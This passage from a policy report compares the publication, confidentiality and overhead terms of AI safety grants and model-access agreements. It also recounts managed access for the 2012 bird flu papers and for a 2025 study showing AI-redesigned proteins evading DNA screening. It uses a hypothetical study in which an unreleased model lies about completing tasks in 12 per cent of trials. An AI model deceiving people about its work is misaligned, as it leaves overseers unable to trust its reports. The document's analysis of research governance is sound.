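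Those terms, which UKRI last revised in April 2026, require the grant holder to publish the results "in accordance with normal academic practice" and the funder's open access policy, whereas most American campus rules only protect a professor's freedom to publish. New versions of the terms normally apply to existing grants immediately, so this one also covers projects that began in 2025. AISI adds that the university owns what it creates but must make every reasonable effort to share the knowledge with the public. The university must also release any software under an open source licence.

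Suppose a professor uses a grant to write a program that searches for inputs that make a power company's AI system fail. No sponsor has asked her to keep anything secret, and if the program works, the grant's terms seem to require her to make it available to everyone, including people who want to cause a blackout.

She may be able to avoid this. UKRI can agree in writing to a different arrangement, and its publication requirement is subject to the university's own procedures, which could include a review for hazards. She could also argue that releasing a working attack tool goes beyond "reasonable effort", or that computer security researchers normally wait for a fix before they publish. Still, she would be wise to get UKRI's written agreement before starting. She would also be wise to leave the details of any attack out of her proposal, because UKRI makes the contents of funded proposals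 public.

### The government's agreement for the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project launched with £15 million and offered £50,000 to £1 million for most projects. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists the original funders, including ARIA, UKRI, Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI later committed $7.5 million.

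AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). When DSIT funds a project, the university signs a standard agreement, which DSIT has published online. The online version contains broken cross-references and a drafting comment, so signed copies may differ in detail. The university owns the results and must acknowledge DSIT's support. The agreement lists publication costs as an eligible expense and includes no pre-publication review.

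The confidentiality clause bars the university from disclosing confidential information "belonging to the Authority" (DSIT) without written consent. The definition of confidential information includes anything the parties develop during the project, and anything derived from it. Read alone, the definition could cover every result. The ownership clause seems to prevent this, because material the university produces belongs to the university, not to DSIT.

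This could go wrong in joint work. If an AISI scientist contributes an unpublished test to the project, the university would probably need DSIT's consent to publish the test, and perhaps also any finding that revealed how the test worked. An extra sentence stating that the university's own findings are never DSIT's confidential information would resolve this.

The agreement gives DSIT much more power to spread results than to suppress them. DSIT receives a permanent licence to everything the university produces. It can use this work to support other projects, and "use" includes publishing it, selling it and letting others use it. DSIT can also publicise details from the university's application and progress reports. If somebody requests information under freedom of information law, DSIT decides whether an exemption applies. Only the university has an explicit duty of confidentiality, though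 DSIT must remove the university's confidential information before publishing the agreement.

A professor who finds a dangerous method under this agreement could therefore lose control of it even if she keeps it out of her paper. DSIT has no obvious reason to publish an attack that AISI would rather prevent, but it could share the method with a less careful team. She would do better to keep such details out of her monthly reports and agree separately with AISI on who may see them.

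DSIT can suspend a grant, or demand full repayment, if a university employee brings the department into disrepute during the funding period. A paper showing that AISI had missed a dangerous capability would embarrass the department. Treating an accurate paper as disreputable conduct would be hard to justify, but a nervous author might still wait until the money had arrived before publishing. Either side can also end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, and DSIT doesn't need to give a reason.

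### Terms that depend on the funder

DSIT's agreement applies only to projects that DSIT funds, and other coalition members may use their own. At a webinar in August 2025, applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI answered that funders would decide on any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and the source of its money. AISI expected extra concerns about commercial or sensitive information in projects backed by venture capital, which goes to companies, whereas universities typically receive grants. It also advised applicants who "anticipate needing to publish results", as nearly all academics do, to check with their assigned AISI expert.

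A university could thus apply without knowing whether it would be free to publish, and it would have little chance to bargain later. AISI described the funding agreement as "typically not negotiable", and successful applicants had two weeks to review, sign and return it. American universities often renegotiated restrictive clauses in the 2000s, but this could take months. If a coalition funder included a veto, a university with a flat rule against vetoes would probably have to refuse the grant.

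The programme did allow for sensitive work. It accepted projects on new threats as well as defences, and applicants could request dedicated computers for security reasons. AISI judged proposals partly on how researchers would disseminate their findings, share them with key stakeholders or apply them in practice. A team that planned to send a dangerous finding only to the affected developers could reasonably claim to be sharing it with key stakeholders.

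The table compares the terms for a university under the two British agreements.

| Term | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project, if DSIT pays |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Required, subject to the university's procedures | Allowed, with publishing costs eligible |
| Software | Open source, unless UKRI agrees otherwise | University owns it, DSIT may use and publish it |
| Confidential information | UKRI staff respect the confidentiality that the research partners require | University must protect DSIT's information |
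| Acknowledgement | Required, with the grant number if available | Required, with DSIT's name and logo where appropriate |
| Indirect costs | UKRI pays a share of the full cost, including indirect costs | 20 per cent of labour costs, or the university's own calculation if DSIT approves it |

The university must acknowledge DSIT's funding and DSIT has the right to publicise the grant, so neither can stay anonymous. Both terms would be acceptable to Stanford, which insists on being free to name its sponsors.

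According to AISI's *The Alignment Project* page, the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants. Universities that found the terms awkward could ask in the meantime for a standard publication clause that binds every funder in a coalition.

### Overhead as a competing reason to refuse

A university may also turn down a safety grant because it pays too little overhead. Suppose a project has £400,000 of direct costs, of which £300,000 is for salaries. Under the simplest option in AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the university could claim 20 per cent of the salaries as overhead, or £60,000. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* programme pays at most 10 per cent of direct research costs, or £40,000. By comparison, a university that recovers overhead at 50 per cent of direct costs would receive £200,000.

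A university can ask AISI for more overhead by submitting its own calculation for officials to check. The Alignment Project also pays all of a project's eligible costs, whereas UKRI pays only a proportion and expects the university to cover the rest. But a university that needs a 50 per cent overhead rate has a good reason to reject the Foresight Institute's money, even if the publication terms are ideal. When a university refuses a safety grant, the reason may therefore be overhead rather than confidentiality.

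### Company grants and credits

Companies that build AI models also fund outside safety research, often by giving free use of their products. Under its terms, OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program supports research "intended to be released and distributed for maximal public benefit". Applicants should not send confidential information. OpenAI may publicise a winner's name and project. Winners may use OpenAI's name to mention the award, which presumably covers a normal funding statement in a paper, but they need written approval for most other uses.

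Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to the company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants*. Winners get up to six months of access and support, with scheduled check-ins, according to its *Safety Research Grants*.

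Both companies' terms take effect when the researcher applies. Under the preamble to Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), anyone who submits an application agrees to the terms, including people who apply on behalf of an institution. A University of California professor can't accept an award's terms for the university, but she could submit a proposal and agree to them before her grants office has seen them. Betty Dong's contract escaped review at the same university in much the same way. These programmes look far more benign, but the university can only know that if somebody reads the terms first.

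Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors have put more than $10 million into the AI Safety Fund, partly to pay for independent tests of the most capable models. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. The Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies founded, has managed it since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* page names the donors and the purpose but gives no grant terms. The forum chose its latest grantees from over 100 proposals, according to its December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

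This change makes the publication terms more important. A researcher with a grant from the fund may be testing a model built by one of the companies behind the fund's manager. If the forum could delay or edit her paper, readers would have the same reason to distrust it as they had with Boots. A university considering such a grant should ask for a written promise that neither the forum nor its members can block publication of the results.

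The available grant terms typically favour openness. UKRI requires researchers to publish, DSIT allows them to, and OpenAI expects them to under its cybersecurity programme. The main uncertainty is what the other funders in the Alignment Project ask for. Most of this evidence also comes from British public funders, and a private foundation concerned mainly with information hazards could write very different terms.

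### Access to unreleased models

Even if funders seldom ask for secrecy, an AI company may require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they can test an unreleased model or examine its internal workings. The agreement is meant to keep the company's plans from competitors and any unfixed flaws from criminals.

The grant terms don't show how often this happens, because a company can set conditions of access separately from anyone's funding. But access is scarce. *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected*, a call for proposals from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), says that outside evaluators already face significant constraints and that tighter security will make access harder. Researchers with few alternatives are in a poor position to dispute a company's conditions. Coefficient Giving wants to fund better technical systems and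 rules for giving outsiders access.

Secrecy about what a researcher receives is compatible with open results. Imagine that a company gives a professor six weeks with an unreleased model. She wants to know how often it lies about having completed a task. She runs 500 trials and finds that it lies in 60 of them, or 12 per cent. The company wants to protect the model's design, the instructions it runs on and its release date. An agreement that most universities could accept might work like this:

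1. The company lists in writing the information it considers confidential, and the list excludes anything that the professor discovers herself.
2. The university's contracts office reviews the agreement and signs it alongside her.
3. She sends the company her manuscript, and it has 30 days to point out any sentence that reveals something on the list.
4. She rewrites those sentences. If the company has found an unrepaired flaw in the model, she may choose to wait for the repair.
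5. After an agreed date she can publish the 12 per cent figure, whatever the company thinks of it.

The third step resembles the review that both Stanford and the American export rules already permit. The University of California would look for the fifth step, because it separates a check for leaked information from a veto. The professor should also make sure she can name the model she tested, at least after its release, because a finding that "an unreleased model lied in 12 per cent of trials" is much less useful to someone deciding whether to buy a particular product.

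She would still depend on the company's goodwill, because it could respond to an unflattering paper by refusing her access to its next model. No clause about the first paper would prevent that. Access for a fixed period covering several models would help, and so would having a third party choose the testers.

### When the secret is the finding

The arrangement fails when the researcher cannot describe her result without revealing what the company gave her. Suppose she studies the model's weights and finds that a particular set of them causes deceptive answers. To describe that finding, she has to describe part of the company's product. If she removes everything confidential from the paper, she may be able to report only that a cause exists somewhere in a model that readers cannot inspect.

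Research on training data has the same problem. If she finds that a company trained its model on thousands of documents explaining how to make a weapon, the contents of the data are both the confidential input and the result. Even her 12 per cent figure could become secret if the company decided never to release the model and had forbidden her to mention its existence.

A broad definition of confidential information can also make an ordinary result confidential. If a company's non-disclosure agreement used a definition as broad as DSIT's but had no clause giving the university ownership of its results, the figure of 12 per cent would arguably be the company's confidential information, because the professor derived it from a confidential model. A contracts office should therefore check how an agreement defines confidential information before searching it for the word "publication".

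Stanford could also object to the study of weights under its rule on confidential data, because a student who couldn't see the weights would have little to contribute. It could object on this ground even if the company promised to let the team publish everything it found.

One way around the problem is to do the research on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The professor could develop a method for finding out why a model lies, publish it with results from the open-weight model, and let the company apply it to its own models in private. A student could write a thesis on the published part. Readers could repeat the experiment, which they could not do with an unreleased model. Thinking Machines Lab's credits would suit a project like this.

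But an open-weight model may not behave like an unreleased one, particularly if the unreleased one is more capable, so a method that finds the cause of lies in the open-weight model may miss it in the other. If the public needs to know about a specific unreleased model, that model has to be studied, and a university that cannot accept the secrecy will have to leave the work to a company, a government institute or an independent evaluator.

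### Why refusals may not be visible

There still seems to be no public record of a university refusing AI safety money over confidentiality. This is roughly what one would expect given terms like UKRI's and DSIT's, since universities have little reason to refuse grants that let them publish. The lack of public cases also makes it less likely that such disputes have been both frequent and bitter, because a professor who lost a large grant over a secrecy clause would have some reason to complain in public.

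The lack of publicly reported refusals does not show that the conflict is rare. Contract offices usually settle disputes privately, and neither side gains much by announcing that a negotiation failed. The American university associations learned of rejected awards only by asking universities to record their negotiations. A record of refusals would also miss a professor who knew her university's rules and never applied, or a foundation that sent its money to an independent charity instead.

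Better evidence would be easiest to find for publicly funded grants. DSIT can publish its signed agreements, and comparing them with the standard version would show any publication restrictions it added for particular projects. A private foundation's agreements would be harder to obtain. The best check would probably be to repeat the American survey for AI safety, with contract offices recording each restrictive term and what they did about it. They would also have to record non-disclosure agreements for access to models, including agreements that bring in no money, which a professor may have signed without telling anyone.

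## Publishing a result while restricting its details: bird flu in 2012 and protein design in 2025

Most campus rules let a professor publish a finding and leave out the dangerous details, but other researchers may have good reasons to want them. Under managed access, the authors publish the main result and a gatekeeper releases the rest only to approved applicants. In December 2011 the US government promised managed access for two bird flu papers, but it had given up on the plan by March 2012. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers set up managed access for a paper on AI-designed proteins.

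### The request to remove details

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people but kills many of those who catch it. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) studied whether the virus could ever spread easily between people, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Both produced modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, an American journal, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*, a British one, so each paper had to cross a border.

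On 12 October 2011, eight members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, began receiving the manuscripts, with instructions to protect them and destroy them after review. The rest of the board's 22 voting members soon joined them, as did two dozen non-voting members and advisers, and the group deliberated for five and a half weeks, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

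The board wanted the authors to publish their general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The government agreed and passed the recommendation on as a non-binding request. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), dated 20 December, also promised to work on secure access for people with "a legitimate need" for the details.

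The health department had no authority over journals, so the government could only ask them to omit details. Fouchier's group disagreed with the advice but had already sent *Science* a revised version, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

### Why the details could not be shared

The researchers lost the fundamental research exclusion when they agreed to limit distribution. *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (NPR, carried by WRVO, 2012) explains that both American and Dutch export controls applied once the groups had agreed to withhold details. When the board met again in March 2012, the organisers needed licences from both governments before the foreign experts could read the new manuscripts. The experts received paper copies and had to return them. The virus had infected people in at least 15 countries, so a permanent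 service for sharing the details with those countries' health laboratories would have needed many more licences than one supervised meeting did.

Freedom of information law was probably another obstacle. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains that a federal agency must release unclassified records on request unless an exemption applies. An agency that stored the missing pages would have needed a legal reason to withhold them from a journalist who requested them. Classifying the pages would have provided that reason, but it would also have shut out most of the foreign scientists the scheme was for. The agency would not have had to retrieve records that only the researchers held, but people also use state records laws to obtain research data, and Kawaoka worked at a state university. Officials told the board only about "various legal and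 security impediments", so it is unclear how much freedom of information law contributed.

The WHO raised practical objections at a meeting in February 2012. Some participants said that knowledgeable scientists could work out the removed details because the methods were not new. Participants also saw no realistic way to send the details to scattered groups around the world and keep them confidential. Under a 2011 agreement, countries that contributed flu samples were supposed to share in the benefits of the research, and some might stop sending samples if the United States withheld results. Critics complained that the organisers had invited so many flu virologists that the outcome was predetermined.

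### The reversal

The board reconsidered both papers on 29 and 30 March 2012. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term. It also thought the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of its findings soon.

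Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that another reason was that officials had said members could not have a sharing system "for only some people and not others", so the board had to choose between full publication and none. The board didn't rank its reasons in its findings, and it isn't known how many members would have voted for managed access if it had been available. But the majority and the dissenters agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive results selectively.

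Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board, complained about the meeting's agenda and list of speakers. CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) reports that NIH denied trying to steer the decision.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Its editors decided not to redact key details or limit access to selected readers in future. The editors of *Science* supported an international system for sharing details with those who needed them. A US policy released that March let agencies ask researchers to redact papers voluntarily, but by June 2017 no agency had reported using this option, according to the National Academies.

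### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier's paper took seven weeks longer to appear than Kawaoka's because the Dutch government treated publication in *Science* as an export. A 2009 EU regulation controls the export of goods and knowledge that could contribute to weapons, and the government required Fouchier to get a licence under it before he submitted the revised manuscript. Once *Science* had the paper, it would have had a constitutional right to print the manuscript. The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* gives the possible penalty for defying the government as six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. Fouchier argued that his work was basic scientific research, which the EU rules exempt, but he applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Science* published the paper on 22 June, according to a letter from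 the European Society for Virology (2015).

Erasmus went to court over the licence requirement and lost in September 2013. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. Because Erasmus had received the licence, the appeal court said, the lower court should never have heard the case. (The Trench dates the decision to 15 July, but Dutch slides published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, give 22 June.)

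The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in biosecurity ethics, told The Trench that most people assumed the old requirement still applied. A researcher who wants a clear answer has to go to court before getting a licence, and the case could keep her paper unpublished for years. Van der Bruggen also doubted that Fouchier's argument was consistent, because Fouchier had sometimes described his work as a search for ways to prevent or treat bird flu.

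American researchers can usually avoid export controls by publishing everything, but Fouchier needed a licence because he wanted to publish. A European university that refuses all publication restrictions from sponsors may therefore still need its government's permission to publish a dangerous result.

### How the 2025 arrangement works

Companies that make DNA to order screen those orders so that nobody can easily buy the genetic code for a toxin. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, reported that open-source AI software could redesign dangerous proteins so that the companies' screening tools did not reliably detect them. The team also developed patches that greatly improved detection. Jon Arizti Sanz, a biosecurity researcher not involved in the work, told The Tech (2025) that the paper was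 one of the first to give "really clear evidence" of the problem.

The project began in late 2023. The team worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and did not publish until the patches were widely in use. The team took this approach from computer security. The two-year delay was far longer than the 90 days for which Stanford normally lets a sponsor delay publication, but the researchers chose it themselves.

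The patches did not make the methods safe to publish. The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, some of whom wanted full transparency and others restraint. It then gave the restricted data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, written by the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, outlines the arrangement:

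1. The material falls into several tiers according to hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.
2. An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request and approves only legitimate scientists doing relevant research.
4. An approved applicant signs an agreement, which includes non-disclosure terms, before receiving anything.
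5. IBBIS can lift the restrictions when the risk has subsided. If it has to close, another trusted organisation takes over.

The team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the service permanently. Horvitz doesn't state its size, but an endowment would be hard for a small project to fund. If a gatekeeper cost $20,000 a year to run and an endowment paid out 4 per cent annually, the endowment would have to be $500,000, more than the whole $400,000 grant in the Stanford example. Ten years of access would cost $200,000, and several projects could share one gatekeeper.

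Microsoft's account does not include the number of applicants or refusals, so it does not show how strict or fast the committee's review is in practice. Interest in managed access has grown since the paper appeared, though that is not evidence that the IBBIS service works. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the non-profit NTI in January 2026, proposes managing access to the AI tools themselves, with tighter rules for riskier tools. It also warns that security has to be balanced against fair access.

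### Why the second attempt had a gatekeeper

The 2025 team had time to plan for disclosure while it was still working on the patches. The flu papers were finished and at the journals before the board saw them, and Fouchier had already announced his results at a conference in Malta. In the middle of a public argument, the government then had to work out who would control access to the details.

Choosing a private non-profit to control access also helped. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, so a non-profit can hold sensitive files without having to release them under that law. A federal agency probably could not have offered the same protection in 2012.

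The two cases also differed in who could use the details. Managed access works best when a small group can put them to good use, as in the protein design case, where DNA companies could patch their screening without every scientist knowing how to defeat the old version. Nobody could patch the flu virus, and the main argument for sharing the flu details was that health officials in many countries could look for the same changes in naturally occurring viruses.

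Finally, *Science* agreed to the restrictions in 2025. Horvitz believes it was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard. Fouchier might have got similar terms there in 2012, but Kawaoka's paper was at *Nature*, whose editors ruled out such terms.

If export rules cover the restricted code, IBBIS may still need a licence to send it to an applicant in another country. Horvitz does not discuss licences in his account.

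### Whether a partly withheld paper counts as published

The fundamental research exclusion probably covers the paper but not the withheld details. The National Academies note that export controls can apply to information removed from a paper. Until the gatekeeper lifts every restriction, a laboratory with foreign students would have to check whether those controls cover the restricted files before sharing them.

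Managed access is harder to use for a thesis. Suppose a Stanford doctoral student helps to find a flaw in AI screening software. She could write about how often the software failed and how well the repair worked, and put the attack code in managed access. Her examiners might want to see the code, but a committee like IBBIS's approves people who are doing relevant research, and marking a thesis may not qualify. Her research group could solve this problem by naming thesis examiners as approved readers when it sets up the agreement. But if the code were her main contribution, Stanford would probably consider the thesis secret and refuse to award a degree for it.

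The same problem affects promotion, because Stanford counts only work that its entire Advisory Board can examine. The published paper would count, but the restricted software would not unless every board member could get access. This would do little harm to the professor who led the project, but a postdoctoral researcher who spent two years writing the software would have much less work to show.

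Most American campus rules would let a professor deposit dangerous code with a gatekeeper if she chose to, but not if a foundation had made it a condition of her grant. Stanford would want a specific date on which she could publish regardless, so "when the risk has subsided" would not be enough. English universities might find managed access easier to accept than full secrecy, because the Charity Commission's guidance already allows restricted access to catalogued material.

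A university that keeps its own copy of the code may also have to release it in response to a public records request. Depositing the code with a non-profit does not prevent this unless the university deletes its copy or has an exemption.

### Checking what readers cannot see

In 2016, Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature* during the bird flu dispute, gave a National Academies committee the main scientific objection to withholding details. He argued that removing key data or methods prevents proper peer review and stops other researchers from building on the work. If nobody tests whether a result can be reproduced, the whole field becomes less reliable. He also worried that young scientists would avoid a subject if they could not be sure of publishing and getting credit.

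Secrecy can also keep people from correcting mistakes about how dangerous a paper is. The National Academies mention two earlier papers, one on a mousepox virus and one on botulinum toxin in the milk supply, that had alarmed biosecurity experts. Some people later argued that both were less useful for misuse than they had first seemed, and that this became clear only because a wide range of technical readers could examine them. If a gatekeeper had restricted those papers, the restrictions might still be in place.

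Managed access partly answers this objection. Peer reviewers can read the full manuscript in confidence, as dozens of people did for the NSABB in 2011, and approved scientists can repeat the work later. In the 2025 case, DNA companies also had their own reasons to check that the patches worked. Readers without access can't verify the details, but they know somebody else could, which they wouldn't know if the details had been left out entirely.

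Imperiale and David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the same committee they accepted that no system could keep information secret forever. They wanted to slow its spread while researchers found ways to reduce the risk, and then release it to everyone. On this view, the scheme can still succeed if the material leaks after three years, as long as the countermeasure took only two. But each new approval adds risk, because every additional reader might leak the material early.

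Campbell had asked who would hold the data and who would decide on access. Imperiale and Relman suggested that scientific societies could take responsibility, with advice from security and policy experts. The 2025 team chose a non-profit and an expert committee instead. Either arrangement can keep the decision away from the authors, but the team still endowed the organisation that judges its critics' applications. A university that copied the model should ensure that the donor cannot choose the committee or withdraw the money after an unwelcome decision.

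Rivals are in the most awkward position. A scientist who suspects that a restricted result is wrong has to explain her plan to the gatekeeper, who may reject it, and Horvitz's account does not describe any appeal. If she is approved, she has to sign non-disclosure terms, and her refutation may be unconvincing without the details she has promised to keep secret. The agreement should at least guarantee that she can publish whether the result held up, and let a journal's reviewers see the restricted evidence behind her conclusion.
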